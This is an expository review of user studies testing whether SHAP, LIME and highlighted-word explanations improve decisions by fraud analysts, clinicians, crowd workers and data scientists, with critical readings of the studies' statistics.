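The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's real review queue. Analysts who work with that queue learn to approve most orders, and this habit causes more mistakes when fraud is more common. If the analysts had made each kind of mistake at the same rate in the real queue as in the experiment, they would have been right on about 77% of orders with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Accuracy would then have been highest with explanations,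 rather than with the data alone as in the experiment.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with the same three analysts and the real fraud rate. The analysts reviewed 500 orders in each condition, and they could now escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers also added two placebos, one listing features chosen at random and the other listing useless features, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

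The new experiment measured financial loss as well as accuracy. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the order's value. Blocking a genuine order counted as a loss of 0.8 times its value, because some customers pay another way and most come back. The table gives the total loss as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy (2021) | Time (2021) | Accuracy (2022) | Revenue lost (2022) | Time (2022) |
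|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Score and useless features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

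This time, seeing the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without significantly changing their accuracy or the revenue lost. The real explanations did no better than the placebos.

Accuracy was also misleading at the real fraud rate. An analyst who approved everything would have let through every fraud but still been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. With LIME, the analysts had their highest accuracy but lost the most revenue. They declined fewer orders than with the score alone and caught 39% of the frauds instead of 49%. These differences could be due to chance, but they show how a display could raise accuracy and still cost the shop money.

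The analysts were more confident with real explanations. They were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the placebos, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information on the screen much lower. They could therefore tell a sensible list of features from a placebo, but they decided about equally well with either, so they probably got little from the content of the sensible lists.

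The analysts worked through the conditions in a fixed order, with the explanations last. Practice should have made them faster by then, so it does not account for their slower decisions with explanations. Novelty may account for part of the slowdown, because SHAP was the first type of explanation they used and the one they were slowest with.

Neither experiment found a significant benefit from adding explanations to the score. The results differed more for the score itself, which was associated with lower accuracy in 2021 and higher accuracy in 2022. The researchers changed several things between the experiments, including the fraud rate and the option to escalate, so the comparison cannot show which changes mattered.

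### Surgeons and the weight of advice

Some medical experiments with contribution charts have lacked a condition in which doctors saw the prediction without the chart. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise one such experiment, in which five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen. The experiment compared doctors who had a prediction and SHAP values with doctors who had neither.

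Hur and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of presenting an AI's advice to doctors, including surgeons: the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with the plot and a clinical explanation. They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is 0 if a person keeps their first answer and 1 if they adopt the AI's. Doctors gave the advice the least weight when they saw the result alone and the most when they saw both the plot and the clinical explanation.

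An increase in the weight of advice does not show that decisions got better. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the AI recommends six. If the surgeon settles on four, the weight is 0.5. If a persuasive explanation moves the order to five, the weight is 0.75. The larger order is an improvement if the patient will need six units, but it wastes blood if the patient will need two. The weight is the same in both cases, so a study could show whether the explanation helped only by comparing cases where the advice was good with cases where it was bad.

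### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

For some medical decisions, nobody knows the right answer even afterwards. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about when to treat it with intravenous fluids and when to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A patient who dies might have died under either treatment. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied how 24 intensive care clinicians used an AI that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors.

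Each clinician treated four patients on screen while thinking aloud. They had no AI help for the first patient and a text recommendation from the AI for the second. They also saw a SHAP chart for the third and a chart ranking five possible treatments for the fourth. The researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done for similar patients.

On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the words alone, and they said the chart increased their confidence more. Because they always saw the chart later, some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the system. The clinicians did not follow the AI more often with the chart. They chose the same combination of treatments as the AI about 42% of the time whatever the display, compared with 33% when they had no AI.

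With only 24 decisions per display, 42% is ten decisions and 33% is eight. Ten out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 60%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the chart.

The recordings are more informative than the agreement rates. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups:

- Seven ignored the AI in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated, meaning that they took up parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others.
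- Three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it.
- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

The AI's recommendation had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions clinicians made with it. They changed their decision completely to match the recommendation in only 12 cases. Much of their agreement with the AI was therefore coincidence.

Doctors negotiated in several ways. One decided to give fluids first and add the recommended vasopressor only if the patient did not respond within a couple of hours. Another was glad to let the AI set the exact amount of fluid once the doctor agreed with its general plan. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" would not capture these decisions. They are also hard to score, even when the right answer is known, because a doctor can accept the sound part of a flawed recommendation.

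The AI first assigns each patient to one of 750 groups with similar measurements, then recommends the treatment that seemed to work best for that group. The SHAP chart explained why the patient belonged to the group, but not why the group should get that treatment. One clinician asked why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would be a reason to start fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice after finding no answer.

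Another clinician had assumed that the AI was relying on the pressure in a large vein near the heart and was puzzled to see urea nitrogen on the chart instead. Trying to work out the AI's reasoning took extra mental effort. Clinicians also tended to rate cases as harder when they had an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant for the SHAP chart. Some of their extra thought went into interpreting the chart, although extra thought about a difficult patient may be worthwhile.

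Clinicians often rejected recommendations for reasons that no chart of feature contributions could have addressed, such as an implausibly small dose. The AI's dosage levels came from statistical groupings of past treatments, and some were far smaller than anything doctors normally order. One clinician said of 75 millilitres over four hours, "To me that's like sprinkling water on her".

### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

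Doctors who use explanations to catch bad advice might study them more closely when the advice looks wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a hospital simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Nineteen intensive care physicians wearing eye-tracking glasses prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, saw a safe or unsafe recommendation from a fictional AI, and then confirmed or changed their doses.

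The recommendation came with four explanations, one of which listed the importance of each feature. Physicians looked at the AI's screen significantly more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the increase was on the recommendation. The average explanation received 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

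Unsafe advice may still have changed how much attention the physicians paid to explanations. The averages differ by a quarter, and Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. The experiment does show that physicians noticed something odd about the unsafe advice, which they could do without an explanation by comparing the recommended dose with their own.

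Gaze is also an imperfect sign of use, because a person may look at a chart for a long time when it is helpful or when it is confusing. Of the four explanations, physicians looked most at the examples from the AI's training data, after adjusting for panel size, but they rated these only 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations as a whole. Physicians who looked at an explanation more did not rate it as more useful, and this held for all four.

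Physicians' final vasopressor prescriptions were much further from the recommended dose after unsafe advice than after safe advice (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute). For fluids, the distances were about equal (155 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and 171 after safe advice). These distances depend partly on how extreme the advice was, so they do not measure vigilance directly, but they give no sign that physicians avoided unsafe fluid doses.

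*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), which also describes a physical simulation, reports that physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one. Their visual attention to the explanations again did not differ between safe and unsafe recommendations. A colleague's encouragement persuaded a minority of physicians to follow unsafe advice. Junior physicians were more likely than senior ones to refer the decision to someone else.

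### What professionals bring, and how few of them take part

Professionals can get information that is missing from the model's data. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis experiment said they would examine the patient next, for example by raising the legs to see whether extra fluid would help. Several trusted such a test more than any of the AI's data. A fraud analyst can escalate an order to a senior analyst, who may then phone the customer. When a recommendation is doubtful, the best response is often to find out more, which most experiments with lay people do not allow.

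Experts also have habits and standards that can protect them from bad advice but make them hard to help. Five of the sepsis clinicians judged the AI by whether it agreed with their own practice, and one said it stopped being useful once it departed from what they would do. By that standard, the AI could never improve on the clinician's decision. Similarly, Bauer and colleagues found that property professionals learned more from SHAP values that supported a view they held confidently than from values that contradicted it.

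Experts are expensive to recruit, so the samples are small. In their review of medical imaging studies, Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however good its design, and any study with 10 to 19 as having at least a moderate risk. Both experiments with three fraud analysts would have a high risk by that rule, and the eye-tracking experiment would have a moderate one.

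Having each expert review more cases only partly compensates for having few experts. Amarasinghe and colleagues collected 3,500 reviews, which is enough to describe how their three analysts worked with each display, but three analysts are too few to learn much about how analysts differ from one another. If one of the three disliked charts, a third of the data would reflect that dislike.

Many studies ask clinicians which explanation they prefer instead of running a full experiment. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its graph was easy to read. The ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) also favoured SHAP, in a study of whether COVID-19 patients needed to go to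 hospital.

Such preferences are useful to a designer choosing between charts, but they are easy to mistake for evidence about decisions. Haas and colleagues, for example, cite the sepsis experiment as showing that explanations improve clinical performance and decision quality. That experiment found higher ratings for usefulness and confidence, but its researchers had chosen a problem in which nobody could say which decisions were right.

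## Highlighted words in decisions about text

Attributions should be easier to check in text than in images. A moderator who sees "husband" highlighted in a hotel review knows which word influenced the model and can read the sentence around it, while a doctor who sees colour over a lung has to work out what the network responded to there. But readers may still not understand why a word matters to the model, and the word's length or the words around it can distort how important it looks.

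### How the words are chosen

The simplest method uses a linear model that ignores word order. It gives each word $j$ in its vocabulary a fixed weight $w_j$ and scores a text as

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ records whether the word appears in the text and $b$ is a constant. If positive scores mean "fake", words with large positive weights count towards "fake" and words with large negative weights count towards "genuine". Software highlights the words in the text whose weights are largest in either direction. These highlights are faithful, because the weights are all there is to the model. But the model treats a word the same way wherever it occurs, so "great" counts just as much in "not great".

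A neural network that processes words in context has no fixed weight for each word, so developers can use LIME or look at the network's attention values, which set how much each word contributes when the network combines the words in a text. Attention values lie between 0 and 1, so they may suggest that a word mattered but not which answer it supported.

Researchers sometimes have a person, instead of software, mark the words that best justify an answer. These marks, called human rationales, are designed to be plausible but are unrelated to what the model computed. They are useful for testing whether more plausible explanations would help. More recently, developers have asked language models to mark the important words themselves, but these marks may not reflect the model's computation either.

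### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the fake ones from people who had only imagined staying at the hotel. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews. The AI was a linear model. The display used shades of blue to highlight the ten words with the largest weights, without showing which answer they supported.

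| Shown with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87.0% |

Workers who saw highlights without the label did slightly but significantly better than those who saw only the review. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain depended on three practice reviews with known answers. One was a fake review full of highlighted uses of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern afterwards.

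When workers did see the label, adding highlights raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points over the advice-only condition. That is an unusually large benefit for an attribution display, but it does not mean that the highlights helped people spot the AI's mistakes. Workers with highlights followed the label 78.7% of the time. Someone who followed 78.7% of the labels at random would be right on

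$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 \approx 71\%$$

of the reviews, which is almost as good as the 72.5% that workers achieved. The two published figures imply that workers followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones, and Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two rates. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have given an accuracy of about 53%.

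People with highlights therefore did better mainly because they deferred more often to an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Some of that deference did not depend on which words were highlighted. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, workers still followed the label 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than when they saw the label alone. The real highlights had a further effect, so the choice of words also mattered.

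Statements about the AI's accuracy had a similar effect. Workers followed the AI more often when they were told it was 50% accurate than when they were given no figure, although 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing. The effect disappeared when they were also told that the AI was correct 5 out of 10 times.

### Colours that give away the answer

A follow-up by Lai, Liu and Tan, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), tested whether people do better if they first learn what the highlights mean. Its three experiments, again on hotel reviews, had 480 participants each. In the second, everyone took a short tutorial with written guidelines and ten worked examples, then judged 20 reviews with different kinds of help.

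Without help, people correctly judged whether a review was fake or genuine about 60% of the time, and highlighting words in blue made no significant difference. Accuracy rose to about 70% when words that suggested a fake review were highlighted in red and words that suggested a genuine one in green. Adding the AI's label did not significantly improve accuracy further.

Lai and colleagues see this as a way to help people while leaving them more control over the decision. But red and green highlights nearly reveal the label, since a reader who sees seven dark red words and three pale green ones can tell that the model classified the review as fake. The gain may therefore be much the same as from seeing the AI's answer. Blue highlights do not reveal the label, so they are a better test of whether people can use the highlighted words.

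The third experiment compared highlights from the linear model with highlights from BERT, a neural network for language. BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%), but people made better decisions with the linear model's highlights than with BERT's LIME highlights, and they did worst with BERT's attention values. Attention highlights don't show direction, which probably explains part of their poor result. LIME highlights do, so something else must explain why people did worse with them than with the linear model's highlights. The linear model's patterns may be easier to learn, because each word always counts the same way.

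Interviews with 16 engineering students showed why readable words can still be hard to use. All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words mattered, and they made up reasons to help them remember. One student's rules included "Chicago is deceptive". A sensible explanation is that the hotels were all in Chicago, and people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. The highlights don't show this, so a reader could not tell that the pattern might fail for a hotel in New York, where a real guest might mention Chicago as a comparison.

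### People who are as accurate as the AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in many earlier experiments, including those on hotel reviews, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people could not do well just by deferring to the AI.

They recruited 1,626 online workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used for admission to US law schools. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. In the advice-only condition, workers saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation in one of these forms:

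- highlighted words that supported the AI's answer
- highlighted words for that answer and for the runner-up, in different colours
- an adaptive display, which highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low

LIME selected the words to highlight in the reviews. For some groups, one of the researchers instead picked a short, convincing phrase for each answer. The explanations for the law-school questions were written arguments based on a test preparation book, so those results are about persuasion in general, not attributions.

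On beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for that answer. People and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but the highlights did not add to the gain. Explanations also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on book reviews or law-school questions.

Explanations made workers more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and law-school questions, workers who saw an explanation tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these two effects cancelled out in the overall scores.

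Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, workers' accuracy was 5% higher with highlights than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so workers noticed them and learned to rely on it less. More workers in that task also said they mostly ignored the AI. The exception may therefore be due more to the AI's obvious mistakes than to the highlights.

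Highlights could add little to the confidence scores, because in each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A worker who read those 25 carefully had a good chance of catching nearly all the mistakes without highlights. Many experiments on attributions leave out the confidence score, which makes the explanations look more useful than they would beside it.

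Showing words for both answers made workers less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but doubting the AI helps only if the person can find the right answer. Neither this display nor the adaptive one significantly improved accuracy over showing only confidence scores. The hand-picked phrases were no more useful than LIME's words, although people liked them. On beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw hand-picked phrases in the adaptive display found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

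Carton et al. (2020) also reported a negative result for toxic comments in "Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity", which *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites.

Some bad reasons are easy to recognise in text. Schoeffer et al. (2024) found that highlighting gendered words affected when people overrode an AI. Someone who objects to a gendered word is judging whether the AI's reason is fair, but an answer reached for an unfair reason can still be correct. Overriding it may therefore be justified without making decisions more accurate.

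### Language models that highlight their own answers

Language models often give several paragraphs of reasoning with an answer, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt called Highlighted Chain of Thought to make that decision easier. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its answer with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

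Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues tested the highlights with 63 students, who each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading comprehension questions, with up to two minutes per answer. The researchers selected answers from models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so that half were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
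|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights checked answers about a quarter faster but accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. They also accepted a few more of the right answers. The highlights seem to have made answers look more credible in general and made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

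Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues note that models are usually right more than half the time, and they estimate that highlights would improve people's accuracy on real datasets. The table gives the point at which that becomes true. If the model is right with probability $p$, the gain on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones when

$$5.7p > 17.4(1-p)$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 0.75. With a model that is right 90% of the time, students would judge about 81% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. However, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90% of the time. People check a model's answers mainly to catch the wrong ones, and the highlights made students worse at that.

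The 5.7-point gain on right answers is also less certain than the 17.4-point effect. Students varied a lot, so if the two groups were about the same size, the smaller difference could easily be due to chance, while the larger one probably is not.

The harm may occur because a matching colour shows only that the model mentioned a fact from the question, not whether it used the fact correctly. If an answer copies two numbers accurately but subtracts them when it should add, the colours highlight both numbers without marking the mistake.

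### Written reasons and highlights

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared highlights with written reasons. Their 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, meaning specifically and for effort rather than ability. Each participant judged 20 short responses in each of five conditions. GPT-4 supplied the labels, reasons and highlights, and the researchers chose the cases so that its labels were right for 16 of every 20.

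The table averages the results for tutors and non-tutors. Overreliance here is the share of wrong decisions on cases where the AI was wrong. The figure for people without AI is how often they made the same mistakes.

| Shown with the response | Correct decisions | Overreliance | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 53% | 6.9 seconds |
| AI's label | 72% | 71% | 6.4 seconds |
| Label and highlights | 73% | 72% | 11.8 seconds |
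| Label and written reasons | 74% | 77% | 11.1 seconds |
| Label, highlights and written reasons | 75% | 78% | 12.0 seconds |

Written reasons significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on it (p = 0.48). Neither significantly changed overall accuracy, and both added several seconds to each decision. People were less accurate than the AI, which was 80% accurate, in every condition.

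The baseline error rate of 53% means that much of what the study counts as overreliance would have happened anyway, since the AI was often wrong on cases that people also found difficult. The AI's label alone raised the error rate on these cases by 18 points, and adding written reasons raised it by about six more.

This evidence is not enough to conclude that highlights are safe. GPT-4 highlighted the parts of a response that met the standard for effective praise. In three of the four cases it got wrong, it had rejected an effective response, so it probably had little to highlight in support of its mistake. Written reasons, by contrast, can support either answer. Highlights might have misled people more if most of GPT-4's mistakes had been accepting ineffective responses.

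Overall, the trained tutors were right less often than the other participants, 71% of the time compared with 75%. They followed wrong advice from the AI less often, but they also overrode the AI in many cases where it was right.

People tend to prefer written reasons to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, each with two explanations of why it was fake or genuine. One explanation was highlighted words from layer-wise relevance propagation, and the other was a short list of reasons from ChatGPT. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured the written reasons, the average was 1.31 for ease of understanding and 1.22 for trust.

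Many participants found the highlights arbitrary. They asked for fewer highlighted words, and one wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". The engineering students had much the same complaint about "Chicago". A few participants liked the highlights for a quick look, and some suggested combining a short explanation with a few well-chosen highlighted words.

These ratings do not show that written reasons would help anyone detect fake reviews. Naveed and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw an explanation for a wrong verdict. To match the reasons to how ordinary people think, the researchers interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake, then instructed ChatGPT to explain its verdicts with cues of that kind, such as overly polished language. But people who relied on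 their own sense of what looks fake in the hotel review experiment did no better than chance, so an explanation built from the same intuitions could be convincing and still wrong.

People can also be wrong about whether a text classifier is improving. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes experiments in which some participants could correct the list of words that a classifier treated as most relevant to a paragraph's topic. Correcting the words did not affect their trust in the classifier or how accurate they thought it was. Participants believed that the classifier became more accurate over time, whether or not they could make corrections, but its accuracy never changed.

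### Saving reading and arguing for a label

Highlights can help a reader by showing where to look in a long text, a benefit that has little to do with explaining the AI. Of the workers who told Bansal and colleagues that they had used the explanations, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said the highlights let them read faster. These are self-reports, and the researchers did not analyse speed. According to Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, Ramírez et al. (2019) found that good highlights reduced the time and effort needed to classify texts, while poor highlights made people less accurate.

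How much time highlights save probably depends on the length of the text. Students checked a language model's reasoning about 15 seconds faster with highlights, but people took about five seconds longer to judge a tutor's short response. A reader can take in a sentence or two at a glance, so highlights there only add something to look at. However, the two studies differ in other ways, and no experiment described here varied only the length of the text.

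Highlights that point to evidence suit quiz games, because players often have too little time to read everything. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) recruited trivia experts and novices to play Quizbowl with a computer teammate that explained its predictions in three ways. According to Bansal and colleagues, one of these used highlights to connect the question with the evidence. The computer quickly found relevant passages, and the player had to combine them and reason about the answer. Bansal and colleagues list this among the studies in which explanations made people more accurate, but the computer was better than top trivia players, so it would have been more accurate playing alone.

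In that game, players could use a highlight whether or not they agreed with the computer. If a passage says that a novel appeared in 1851 and the question is about a novel from the 1920s, the player can see that the passage does not fit. The highlight helps only if the player makes that check.

Highlighting only the words that support the AI's answer shows the reader one side of the evidence. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that starts with praise and ends badly. If the AI calls the review positive and the display highlights only the opening, a hurried reader may stop there and miss the ending. Highlighting the most negative sentence as well gives the reader a reason to continue, but this did not raise overall accuracy in their experiments.

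The same highlight can guide readers to the facts in a question and make the answer look well supported. It had both effects on the students checking language models, so they finished sooner and missed more mistakes.

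## How data scientists misread attribution plots

Before a loan officer or doctor sees a model's prediction, a data scientist has usually judged the model fit to use, perhaps with the help of attribution charts. The data scientist can misread a chart, misunderstand what the attribution method calculates, or read an accurate chart correctly but trust it too much. Clearer axis labels might prevent misreadings, but they won't make anyone ask why an accurate chart looks odd.

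### Faults planted in census data

For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They built those problems into a task, then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000.

Participants received the data, the model, a short tutorial and one of two tools. Five used the SHAP software with a model built from decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, or GAM, which calculates a separate curve for each column and adds up the results. Its charts show these curves directly, so it doesn't need an attribution method.

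| Problem | Form it took in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of the high earners had their age replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" counted as different employers | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in bands of 30 | 3 of 11 |
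| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A question asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues graded generously, giving credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests. The last two questions nearly stated the problem, and people could answer them from general experience. The first four problems were faults in the data. Participants noticed these faults in 11 of 44 opportunities, although the questions directed them to the affected columns. They still rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7 on average.

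The false ages created a spike at 38 in the chart of age against income. The chart accurately showed what the model had learned from the altered data, which was that 38-year-olds tend to earn a lot. One GAM user read the chart correctly and had no idea why 38 should matter, but decided that it "makes sense". A SHAP user ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with the chart, and reported complete confidence. But the test used the same altered data, so it could not have shown that the ages were wrong.

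The same SHAP user said of the software, "this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. A tool's popularity is some evidence that it calculates Shapley values correctly, but not that the ages in a particular dataset are real.

By contrast, two participants made little use of their tool. One stopped trusting SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated the scores.

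### What the bars mean

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Participants saw charts for a single prediction, for a single column and for the whole model, and described what the axes represented. The table shows how well they described the score axis.

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | Single column | Whole model |
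|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Writing a definition is harder than using a chart, so these figures may understate what people could do. But many in the last group mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the correct answers in the data.

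SHAP's summary chart of the whole model has one horizontal bar per column, with the longest at the top. The length of a bar is the column's average absolute SHAP value across everyone in the training data, so it shows how far the column moves a prediction from the baseline on average. A bar of 0.7 for age doesn't mean that anyone has a 70% chance of a high income. The chart also doesn't show whether a column raises or lowers predictions, or for how many people.

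One SHAP user thought the top columns looked reasonable and concluded that the model "does not seem to be very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias". The chart cannot support this conclusion, because a short bar for race could come from a large effect on a small group, and a column such as marital status can carry information about sex. The same person thought the model was right to predict that widowed people earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. Another SHAP user saw marital status at the top and took it as a reason to doubt the model.

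Kaur and colleagues showed about half of the participants charts of the whole model and of single predictions with the column names rearranged, so that the least important columns appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts affected them. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and just as willing to put the model into use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness for use above the midpoint of the scale.

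GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, and with less effort. The two groups saw different models as well as different charts, so either could explain the difference in the survey results.

### Averages that hide direction

In *Summarize with Caution* (2022), ten experienced developers described their working habits to Okeson, Caruana and colleagues. All ten used summary charts that averaged scores in this way. This averaging can hide information. Suppose, for example, that a bank makes a summary chart for 100 applicants it has turned down, measuring their scores relative to the average risk of all its applicants.

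| Column | Effect on predicted risk | Length of the bar | Average with signs kept | Highest score minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +10 points for all 100 | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| Years in current job | +10 for 50 people, −10 for the other 50 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Past bankruptcy | +50 for 20 people, 0 for the other 80 | 10 | +10 | 50 |

The three bars are the same length. A data scientist who sees only the chart could tell a colleague that a short time in the job counts against these applicants, even though the column lowers the predicted risk for half of them. The chart also doesn't show how much a past bankruptcy affects the predictions for the 20 people who have one.

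Okeson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model of the census data. Capital gains ranked third on the usual chart, with an average score of 0.73, ahead of weekly working hours at 0.43. But capital gains were among the three most influential columns for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by average score but second by the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because a few people had unusually large losses.

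### Two meanings of importance

A data scientist who can read every bar in an attribution plot may still misunderstand the method that produced it. In Cursor's *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology discuss their 2022 study of what data scientists expect from local importance scores. Gradient methods measure the effect of only a small change in a feature, while ablation methods replace its current value with others.

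Suppose a car insurer's model adds 20 points to the predicted risk of every driver under 26 and otherwise ignores age. For a driver of 20, a gradient method gives age a score of zero, because being slightly older wouldn't change the prediction. An ablation method gives age a high score, because most other ages would remove the 20 points. Both scores are correct, but only the ablation score shows that the driver's age raised the predicted risk.

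Many of the data scientists in the study had mistaken expectations about what the methods do. Some expected a score to combine two meanings that Collaris calls "totally incompatible". Weerts thinks convenience is part of the problem, because people can import a popular software package and get attractive charts without learning what it calculates.

### When LIME, SHAP and gradients disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They mostly looked at the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all knew that the sizes of LIME and SHAP scores are not comparable.

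One of them described a loan refusal in which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. But the prediction was the same in both cases, and two valid definitions of an absent feature can give the same feature attributions with opposite signs, as they did for income in the earlier bank example.

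Krishna and colleagues also measured how much six methods disagreed. For a model that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over individual pixels was 0.001. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) also reports notable differences in the size and sign of scores for models built from decision trees.

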